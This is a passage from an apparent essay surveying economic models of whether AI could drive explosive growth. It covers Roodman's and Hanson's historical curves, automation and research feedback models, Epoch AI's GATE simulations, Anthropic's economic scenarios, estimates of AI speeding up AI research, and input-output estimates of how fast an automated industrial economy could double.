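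| 1970–1980 | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

The equation implies that growth should have quadrupled over these seven decades, but actual growth fell by about a quarter. Its estimates are too low for the post-war boom and too high for the whole period since 1980.

Roodman found a similar pattern over a longer period. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and checked where actual output fell in the forecast range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the observations since 1990 were all low in the range. The model treats shocks at different times as independent, so its errors should not cluster like this.

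The forecast date of the explosion also keeps moving later as data are added. When Roodman used data only through 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding another nineteen years of data moved it sixteen years later, to 2047.

Davidson gave the model little weight as a guide to when AI will transform the economy, partly for these reasons. The equation forecasts growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast it has been growing, so it predicts growth of about 7% by 2020, twice the recent average. The starting rate matters a lot because the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest. With *b* at 0.55, output becomes infinite after 26 years if growth starts at 7%, and after 52 years if it starts at 3.5%.

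When Davidson adjusted the model to start from 3.5% growth, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies, moved it to 2110 or later. He thought these adjustments might be too large if recent growth has been unusually slow, but he still trusted the adjusted forecasts more than the original.

### Hanson's sequence of eras

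The economist Robin Hanson explained the same history as a sequence of foraging, farming, and industrial eras, rather than a steady rise in the growth rate. In his account, the growth rate was roughly constant within each era and changed abruptly between eras. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the economy's present doubling time at 15 years. He wrote that, if history was a guide, the economy might enter a new era within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

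His reasoning can be roughly reproduced with Roodman's data. Output doubled about every 200,000 years among foragers, every 900 years between 5000 BCE and 1500, and every 18 years between 1950 and 2019. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 220 at the first change and 50 at the second. A third fall of similar size would reduce it to one to four months. The economy would then grow about sevenfold in a year at the slow end of that range and several thousandfold at the fast end.

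The timing comes from a similar comparison. Output doubled about seven times between 5000 BCE and 1500, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. If eras last a similar number of doublings, the industrial era is nearly over. In a 2000 paper quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson expected the change within the next century.

These estimates are extremely fragile because they rest on two past transitions. Hanson's 1998 range for the doubling time includes both four years and one month. Doubling in four years means annual growth of 19%, which is too slow to count as explosive by Davidson's standard, while doubling in one month means growth of about 400,000% a year. By 2000, Hanson was suggesting a doubling time measured in days.

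Hanson's model adds together several exponentials,

*Y* = *c*₁e^(*r*₁*t*) + *c*₂e^(*r*₂*t*) + *c*₃e^(*r*₃*t*),

with one term for each era. A term with a very small *c* and a large *r* is negligible for a long time, then overtakes the others. If a new sector doubled every four months or so, it would go from 1% of output to 99% in about five years. World growth would look ordinary until shortly before the change. Decades of steady growth are therefore strong evidence against Roodman's curve but almost no evidence against a new era of Hanson's kind.

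Roodman re-examined Hanson's approach and found it odd that the sum, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to notice. He also pointed out that the approach still implies infinite output within a finite time, because the eras shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would fit. If every era lasts seven doublings and each era's doubling time is a fiftieth of the previous era's, the next era takes about two and a half years and the one after it less than three weeks.

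Roodman also questioned Hanson's prehistoric data. Hanson had rejected the older population estimates, from 1960, as "forty year old speculations" and used newer ones. One of these came from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, which can't show how many other people there were. Another apparently contained an arithmetic error, since its stated population density and inhabited area imply 9.65 million people, but the published figure was 0.5 million. Roodman went back to the older estimates, though only because nobody had clearly improved on them.

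### Other curves through the same history

Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE. But Hanson doesn't propose a single rate, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. The pattern of errors in Roodman's model favours Hanson, since a smooth curve fitted through a sudden jump will be too low just after the jump and too high later. But the figures for 1500 to 1820 favour Roodman, because growth was already four times its farming-era average before industry could have much effect on the world total.

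A sequence of eras also has more adjustable parameters than a single hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is no closer to the truth. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that people on all sides of this debate rarely measure systematically how well their curves fit.

Another proposal is that growth slows between jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. It also found that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods, and reported that professional forecasts fit it too. If productivity is 100 and gains two points a year,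 it grows by 2% now but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The growth rate would keep falling until the yearly gain increased again.

These three readings of history imply very different peaks in growth this century. Roodman's curve leads to explosive growth by the middle of the century, Hanson's eras to ordinary growth followed by a sudden jump, and Philippon's straight lines to a gradual slowdown unless there is another jump. More data from the distant past would probably not show which reading is right, because there has been only one world economy. Roodman considered testing his model separately on regions that had little contact before 1500, but Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and the record for the Americas is too short and uncertain.

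### Why growth stopped accelerating

Explaining the acceleration would be more useful than fitting another curve to it. The standard explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but they can use the same method of ploughing.

Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output. If technology doubles as well, each worker and machine becomes twice as productive, so output quadruples. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it can triple all four inputs, which multiplies output by nine. Growth accelerates because doubling every input, including technology, more than doubles output.

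For most of history, extra output could support a larger population. A larger harvest kept more children alive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced larger harvests. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The same change later spread around the world, and the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output still paid for more machines and research, but these were not enough to keep growth accelerating without more people.

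On this account, growth became steady because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find. Suppose that every time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes four times as many researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology will then improve by 2% a year, no matter how many researchers there are. This also explains why world population could grow about sixfold after 1870 without making the richest economies grow faster and faster. World growth kept rising until the 1960s, but this was because population was growing rapidly and poorer countries were catching up.

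The explanation is incomplete, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per head kept growing at about 1.7%. Roodman therefore thought the steady growth of the past two centuries might be only a temporary departure from the long-run acceleration. The usual reply is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research, though that share can't rise forever.

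The loop could start again if machines could do the work of people, including research. Extra output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again, without the population having to grow. Davidson's deeper reason for not using Roodman's model to predict *when* AI will transform the economy is that the model assumes the loop is already running, so it can't show when machines will restart it.

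Even then, the old equation wouldn't necessarily produce explosive growth this century. Suppose machines restart the loop in 2050, with *b* at 0.5. If growth starts at 3%, it reaches 30% about sixty years later, in roughly 2110. If it starts at 7%, the rate Roodman's equation gives for an economy of today's size, it reaches 30% in about 22 years. But these figures come from an economy of humans, who take about two decades to raise and train. Firms can copy a computer program in seconds, so the growth of a machine workforce would depend mainly on how quickly they could build the hardware to run it.

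## How automating labour and research could raise growth

If machines could do all the work that people do, an economy could add workers by investing, as it now adds factories. In standard growth models, this would speed up growth in two ways. First, capital would no longer run short of workers, so just reinvesting output could produce fast, steady growth. Second, machines could do research, which would restart the loop between output and ideas and could make growth accelerate.

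### Capital with a fixed workforce

Economists often describe production with an equation such as

*Y* = *AK*^0.35 *L*^0.65,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. The exponents show how much each input matters. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 27%, because the same people have to operate twice as much equipment.

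If an economy invests a share *s* of its output and a share *δ* of its capital wears out each year, then

growth of capital = *sY*/*K* − *δ*.

Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed technology invests 25% of its output, produces output worth a third of its capital each year, and loses 5% of that capital to wear. At first, capital grows by 3.3% a year but output grows by only 1.2%, so output per unit of capital falls. When it reaches one fifth, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops, with output about 32% higher than at the start. If the economy invested 50% of its output, output would eventually reach 91% above its starting level, but growth would still stop.

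### Machines that do all the work

If machines do all the work and nothing else is scarce, doubling the machines doubles output. Output per unit of capital, *v*, then stays constant however much capital the economy has, and

growth = *sv* − *δ*.

With the same numbers as before, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or 3.3%. This growth no longer fades, but it is about as fast as the world economy already grows, so full automation is not enough for explosive growth. If the economy saved 35% of its output and its machines produced output equal to their own value every year, growth would be 35% × 1 − 5%, or 30%.

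| Share of output saved | Growth if *v* is 1/3 | Growth if *v* is 1 | Growth if *v* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% | 45% |
| 35% | 6.7% | 30% | 65% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 45% | 95% |

With *v* at one third, even an economy that saved everything would grow by only 28%. The case for explosive growth from automation alone therefore depends on machines being cheap relative to what they produce. They might be, because a machine that replaces a worker adds what the worker would have produced, whereas most of today's capital needs people to run it.

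Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate how cheap such machines would have to be. In their model, the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, labour has an exponent of 0.7, and technology doesn't improve. Ignoring depreciation, they found that growth exceeds 30% if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person. They put *c* at about $15,000, from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and the price of computer chips when they wrote. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough.

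The $15,000 would cover computing and electricity, but not a robot body, if the software were as efficient as the brain. In this model, growth is proportional to *s* and to *c*^(−0.7). If an AI worker cost $150,000, an economy that saved 20% would grow by about 6% before depreciation. Delays of a few years between investing and having the new workers made little difference to Erdil and Besiroglu's result.

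Falling machine prices would raise growth, because each year's savings would buy more machine workers than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by Hanson in which growth is 4.3% a year until intelligent machines are widely used, then rises close to the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%.

### Adding research

Better technology raises the output of every machine, so research could make growth accelerate even if machine prices stayed the same. Suppose that

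growth of productivity ∝ *A*^(−*β*) *R*^*λ*,

where *R* is the amount of research. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as technology advances.

A permanent doubling of research speeds up productivity growth only until the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels out the extra research. By then, productivity is 2^(*λ*/*β*) times what it would otherwise have been, so the ratio *λ*/*β* measures the long-run return to research.

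The usual estimate comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu take from it a ratio of 0.32 for the US economy, which means that doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If *λ* is 1, *β* is about 3.1, and each time productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement requires almost nine times as much research.

Whether growth accelerates depends on this ratio and on how much of production comes from inputs that investment can increase. Output *Y* is proportional to *AK*^*m*, where *m*, the exponent on these inputs, is 0.35 when people do the work and 1 when machines do all of it.

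If capital grows roughly in step with output, the production equation requires productivity to rise in proportion to *Y*^(1−*m*). If research also grows in step with output, it can keep productivity growing at a constant rate along a path proportional to *Y*^(*λ*/*β*). Growth accelerates when research can deliver more than production requires, so the condition is

*λ*/*β* + *m* > 1.

With *m* at 0.35, the sum is 0.67, so growth fades unless the workforce grows. A workforce growing by 1% a year supports output growth of about 2% a year. With *m* at 1, the sum is 1.32 and growth accelerates. Growth accelerates whenever *m* is above 0.68, so it could do so even if land and other fixed inputs had a combined exponent of just under 0.32.

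Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on the same return to inputs that can accumulate without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu consider his argument relatively strong, partly because models of this kind also fit the historical pattern of growth. Each of its premises could still be wrong.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Machines can do almost all work | People, land or energy remain essential, with a combined exponent above 0.32 |
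| Research grows in step with output | Research still needs human researchers, or society spends its extra income on other things |
| The return to research stays near one third | Useful discoveries start to run out, or experiments cannot keep up with the supply of researchers |
| The economy keeps investing a large share of output | People who expect to be much richer save less |
| More research leads to better technology in use | Institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of researchers |

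The first premise matters most. If *m* is 1, any constant return to research above zero is enough for growth to accelerate. If the return were 0.1 instead of 0.32, an exponent above 0.9 would still be enough.

An economy can meet the condition and still accelerate slowly. Suppose machines do all the work, the economy saves 25% of its output, 5% of capital wears out each year and productivity initially grows by 1% a year, with *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3.1. If output per unit of capital starts at one third, growth starts at 4.3% and takes about fifty years to reach 30%. If the ratio starts at 1, growth starts at 21% and reaches 30% in about nine years. The cost of the first generation of machine workers could therefore matter more for peak growth this century than the return to research.

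### GATE and the effects of partial automation

Growth could also jump before machines can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating a large share of tasks within a few years would raise output so much that growth could be explosive during those years.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model to simulate such a transition, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts.

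- **AI development:** Investment in chips, chip factories, data centres and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
- **Automation:** More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More computing power for running AI provides more digital workers for those tasks.
- **The wider economy:** Human workers, digital workers and other capital produce output, and the economy invests part of it in more AI.

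In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding capital quickly is costly, energy is limited, and users can add a fixed input such as land.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised to find that, with the model's default settings, world growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year required AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks.

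A simple calculation helps to explain how 30% could be enough. GATE's default setting gives an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and those that people still do limit output. But if displaced workers all move to those remaining tasks, and machines make the automated ones almost free, the effective workforce can grow to about 2.5 times its size. If capital keeps up, output can rise by the same factor. Annual growth then depends as much on the speed of automation as on its extent, since the same rise in output means growth of 20% a year if it takes five years, but less than 5% if it takes twenty.

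Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% once AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

They don't treat these numbers as forecasts. They considered the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the IMF now projects 3.2% for that year. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Adding the first two obstacles reduced that share to around 15%, still far more than anyone was investing. Potlogea and Ho suggested several explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation and the uncertain cost of automating physical work, but could not identify the main one.

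The gap in investment is a serious problem for the growth results, because they depend on a rapid build-up of capital. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model overstates how easily money can turn into automated work. The model treats all tasks alike, so automating physical work is no harder than automating paperwork, and it leaves out shortages of training data and the slow spread of new technology through firms. But GATE could also understate growth, because it leaves out productivity growth outside AI. Some AI researchers also think that AI could improve its own software much faster than the model allows.

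Potlogea and Ho concluded that confident sceptics and confident believers are both probably wrong. The simulations support the weaker claim that partial automation can produce double-digit growth, but are much less useful for predicting when, or whether, there will be enough investment.

### Scenarios with growth of 15% and 18%

Other models have produced growth faster than an ordinary boom but short of an explosion. The 18% productivity growth that Karger and colleagues cited comes from a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks until they can do everything people can.

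*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reached almost as high a figure with much less automation. The report, for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, presents three scenarios for the US economy up to the start of 2030 and gives them no probabilities. Without AI, output would grow by 2% a year.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
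|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all work, or almost half of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The 15.4% is a change in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary annual increase of 16.6%. Even so, world output would grow by only about 6.4%, much the same as in 2021, if the United States makes up a quarter of the world economy, as before, and the rest grows by 3%.

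The result also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. They acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they expect that investors around the world will finance the computers and that firms will build them within a year or two. The table shows how the extreme scenario changes with this assumption.

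| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Capital above its path without AI | Output above its path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| 3% (main assumption) | 56.3% | 32.4% |
| 6% | 67.1% | 37.2% |
| No limit at an unchanged price | 82.2% | 43.3% |

These figures are levels of output, not growth rates. In the main version, slightly less than half of the gain in log output comes in the final year. If the same share came in the final year of the version with scarce capital, growth that year would be about 11% instead of 15.4%.

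Even that would need a lot of investment. The US capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output, so having 56% more of it by 2030 means investing about two extra years' worth of output in less than four years. The version with scarce capital still requires more than one extra year's worth. Foreign investors could pay for some of this if the boom were in the US, but not if it were worldwide.

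Research contributes almost nothing to the 15.4%. In the model, research spending is a fixed proportion of output at any given date, so a 32% larger economy does about 32% more research. This raises the growth of the stock of ideas only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and by 2030 the stock is 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Even if the extra research continued for decades, the stock would be only about 10% larger. Korinek and colleagues also use Bloom's estimate, but they measure research and ideas in different units and so get a return of 0.35.

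The effect is small partly because the end date is early, and partly because the model simplifies by setting AI's progress in advance in each scenario. New ideas in the model therefore don't make AI better at automating work, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. It also lists the reviewers' unresolved criticisms. Some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimated AI's effect on technological progress. The scenarios exclude highly capable robots, which could raise growth further but would take time to build.

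Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it, then put the answers into the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year before 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked a smaller group of Americans directly about growth, their median was only 2.8% a year, even for 2045–2049. The two surveys cover different people and dates, but the gap suggests either that the public doesn't work out what its views on AI imply for growth or that the model overstates how much AI use raises output.

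### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest feedback could come from AI research, since better AI could help produce still better AI within months. AI developers already use their own systems heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code in 2021–2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could write and edit entire files. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending shows how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make progress.

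*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more direct measures. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In another set of figures, lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Self-reported gains can be wrong, and more code isn't necessarily more progress. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often failed at complicated debugging.

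To judge whether these gains could sustain themselves, Cunningham and colleagues modelled a loop with three links. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI, which then adds to research. Progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or computing power if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

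Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first term was estimated by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1. That is three times Bloom's estimate for the US economy as a whole.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. On the scale they used, the third term is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimated from engineers' reported gains that each one-point rise has made research around 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents, but that this percentage is rising.

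The strength of the loop, *f*, is then about 0.6. If it stayed there, the loop would eventually multiply the effect of any outside boost to AI progress by 1/(1 − *f*), or about 2.5. AI progress could therefore speed up a lot before the loop became self-sustaining.

The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and the table shows what each would imply with their other numbers unchanged.

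| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The highest estimate would put the threshold below 9%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. That estimate also covers all of model development, whereas the one they chose covers only the first stage of training. But research inputs may now be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

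In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The recent pace of AI progress doesn't settle whether one will happen either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI can enter a self-amplifying phase before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can happen without such a phase.

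An acceleration could also be short. AI may automate coding but still need people to choose which experiments to run, or there may not be enough computing power for the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. Attempts to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power have been inconclusive.

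Uneven progress would cause a similar problem. Suppose that training requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

To raise world growth, AI also has to get better at tasks outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that raise output across the economy. Narrow abilities could improve explosively while broad ones improved slowly, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a business decision was right.

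If broad abilities do improve, a larger economy could pay for more computing power, which would strengthen the loop. With the research loop at 0.6, spending on computing power for training would have to add 0.4 to bring the total to 1. If that spending rose in proportion to output, each additional point on the index would have to raise output by about 6%, or somewhat less if the larger economy also paid for more computing power for research.

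Nothing close to this has happened in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three. But AI companies have roughly tripled their revenue each year and raised far more money from investors than they earn, so they can keep buying computing power for some time before AI has much effect on world output.

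## How fast a self-expanding industrial economy could double

A fully automated economy would still need steel, electricity, buildings and existing machines to build new machines. How fast it could expand depends on how long its machines take to produce a second set of machines and the mines, power stations and chip factories that support them.

### From AI-directed workers to self-copying factories

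Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the growth of a self-expanding industrial economy into three stages. They present the paper as a rough research note and warn that they are not very confident in its methods.

| Stage | What changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI plans production and coaches manual workers | Physical output rises about tenfold |
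| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do all physical work, including making robots | Robots double in number about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines build larger structures | Machines double in number within days or weeks |

In the AI-directed stage, manual workers might wear phones or other sensors so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance would double workers' output, that better management would triple firms' output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to about tenfold. In *The industrial explosion*, their summary for an online forum, they expect the increase within a few years. If it took five years, growth would average 58% a year, so this stage alone would count as explosive growth.

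A tenfold gain is probably too high. The best workers often work for the best-run firms, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. More productive workers also need more machines and materials. The production equation used earlier has a labour exponent of 0.65, so ten times as much effective labour raises output only 4.5-fold if capital stays the same.

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would need robots. Many might be shaped like people at first, because most existing equipment was designed for human workers. Factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, and the whole network would grow without any single robot having to copy itself.

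Robot production would also speed up as robots got cheaper. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories and robots can produce twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the US economy and between one and ten for various industries, but only 0.2 for computer chips. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

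The researcher Carl Shulman described the same feedback for chips in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman*. By his estimate, doubling the number of chip researchers has produced four to five doublings of computing power. If AI does the research, each doubling of computing power can therefore take less time than the one before, until some other input runs short.

### Turning replacement time into growth

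Suppose a set of machines takes *T* years to produce output worth as much as the machines themselves. If the economy reinvests everything and each new machine starts work immediately, then

continuous growth rate = 1/*T*, and doubling time = *T* ln 2.

With *T* equal to one year, the economy doubles every 8.3 months. If the new machines start work only at the end of the year, doubling takes twelve months, so delays slow growth even when machines are very productive.

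| Doubling time | Growth over a full year |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 41% |
| 12 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 300% |
| 3 months | 1,500% |
| 1.8 months | 10,000% |

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the replacement time partly from US manufacturing data. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital, which suggests a replacement time of about two years. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots doing that work would also cost money. But robots could work through the night, and better management might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They concluded that robots could initially double in about a year or less.

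Their other estimate starts from the price of a humanoid robot, which they put at about $100,000. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year, and so pay for itself in five months.

However, the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a firm normally spreads that cost over ten years but the number of robots has to double every year, the yearly charge for the factory is ten times as high. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections lengthened the doubling time to one or two years, and removing the cost of human managers and engineers brought it back to about one year.

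Neither calculation is precise. Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as about a year in most of the note, but as "a few years" in one summary. If "a few" means three, growth would be about 26% a year rather than 100%. The manufacturing figure also leaves out power stations and mines, which need a lot of capital for the value they produce.

### An estimate from the whole supply chain

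In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder (2026) included the mines and power stations by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion data record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, looked for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if people consumed nothing. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this in the 1930s. The condition is

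*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *λKx*,

where *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is the part that industries use up as materials, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *λKx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *λ*. With only one industry, this simplifies to

*λ* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*.

If, for example, each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, and requires 80 cents of capital, *λ* is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year. The economy then doubles every thirteen months.

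Binder assumed that machines could do all the work but that production methods otherwise stayed the same. The table adds his assumptions one at a time and shows growth over a full year, converted from his continuous growth rates.

| Assumption added | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories working their present hours | 0.61 | 14 months | 84% |
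| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 0.56 | 15 months | 75% |
| Factories work emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 months | 120% |
| Mining needs twice the capital, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 38% |

If factories could run every hour of the week, the last two rates would rise to 0.95 and 0.57. Binder expected an automated economy to operate between emergency hours and this theoretical limit. His growth rates for other rich countries, based on less detailed data, were similar to those for the United States.

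The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy could double. A $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy would take much longer to double because steel mills, power lines and buildings take longer to produce output equal to their own value. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at present working hours.

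The $30,000 figure is an assumed cost under mass production. Binder put the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Davidson and Hadshar used a range of $30,000 to $150,000. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's shorter account, reports that the manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. None of these robots can yet replace a human worker, so the prices show only that the hardware could be cheap.

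Consumption matters far more, reducing growth in the table from 80% to 38%, only slightly above the threshold for explosive growth. The 38% figure depends on an illustrative rule for how much people would save. In his shorter account, Binder calculated that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, or grow 52% a year. He expected competition between firms and countries to keep investment high, but the input-output tables can't show whether it would.

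The estimates could also be too low, because businesses would redesign production once human labour was no longer needed. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* considers three such changes: removing buildings and services that exist only for human workers, copying the best factories, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Removing the capital that serves only human workers raises the maximum rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 1.15, before accounting for delays or consumption. At that rate, output would more than triple in a year.

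These rates are for physical production, not GDP, and they assume full automation. A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. The calculation does show that factories using existing methods could make more factories fast enough for an industrial explosion if they didn't need people, which removes one common reason for doubt.

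### The first doubling

Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery, to grow at the maximum rate immediately. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models how the US economy could change while keeping consumption at or above its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because rapid growth needs far more of them than the country now makes. Energy production grows much more slowly because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

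If the economy saves half of its output and new equipment takes six months to become productive, US energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. If total US output grew by 17% while the rest of the world, which produces three-quarters of world output, grew by 3%, the world economy would grow by about 6.6%, hardly faster than in 1964. The first few years of a US boom would therefore not be enough to set a dramatic record for world growth.

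In a simplified version of the model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into self-expanding factories at the start, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Cutting the initial investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the factories' own output.

Robot production is starting from a very low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots and about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025. It estimates that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, while production across all types of robot has doubled about every three years. The rapid growth of humanoids therefore partly reflects how few were made at first.

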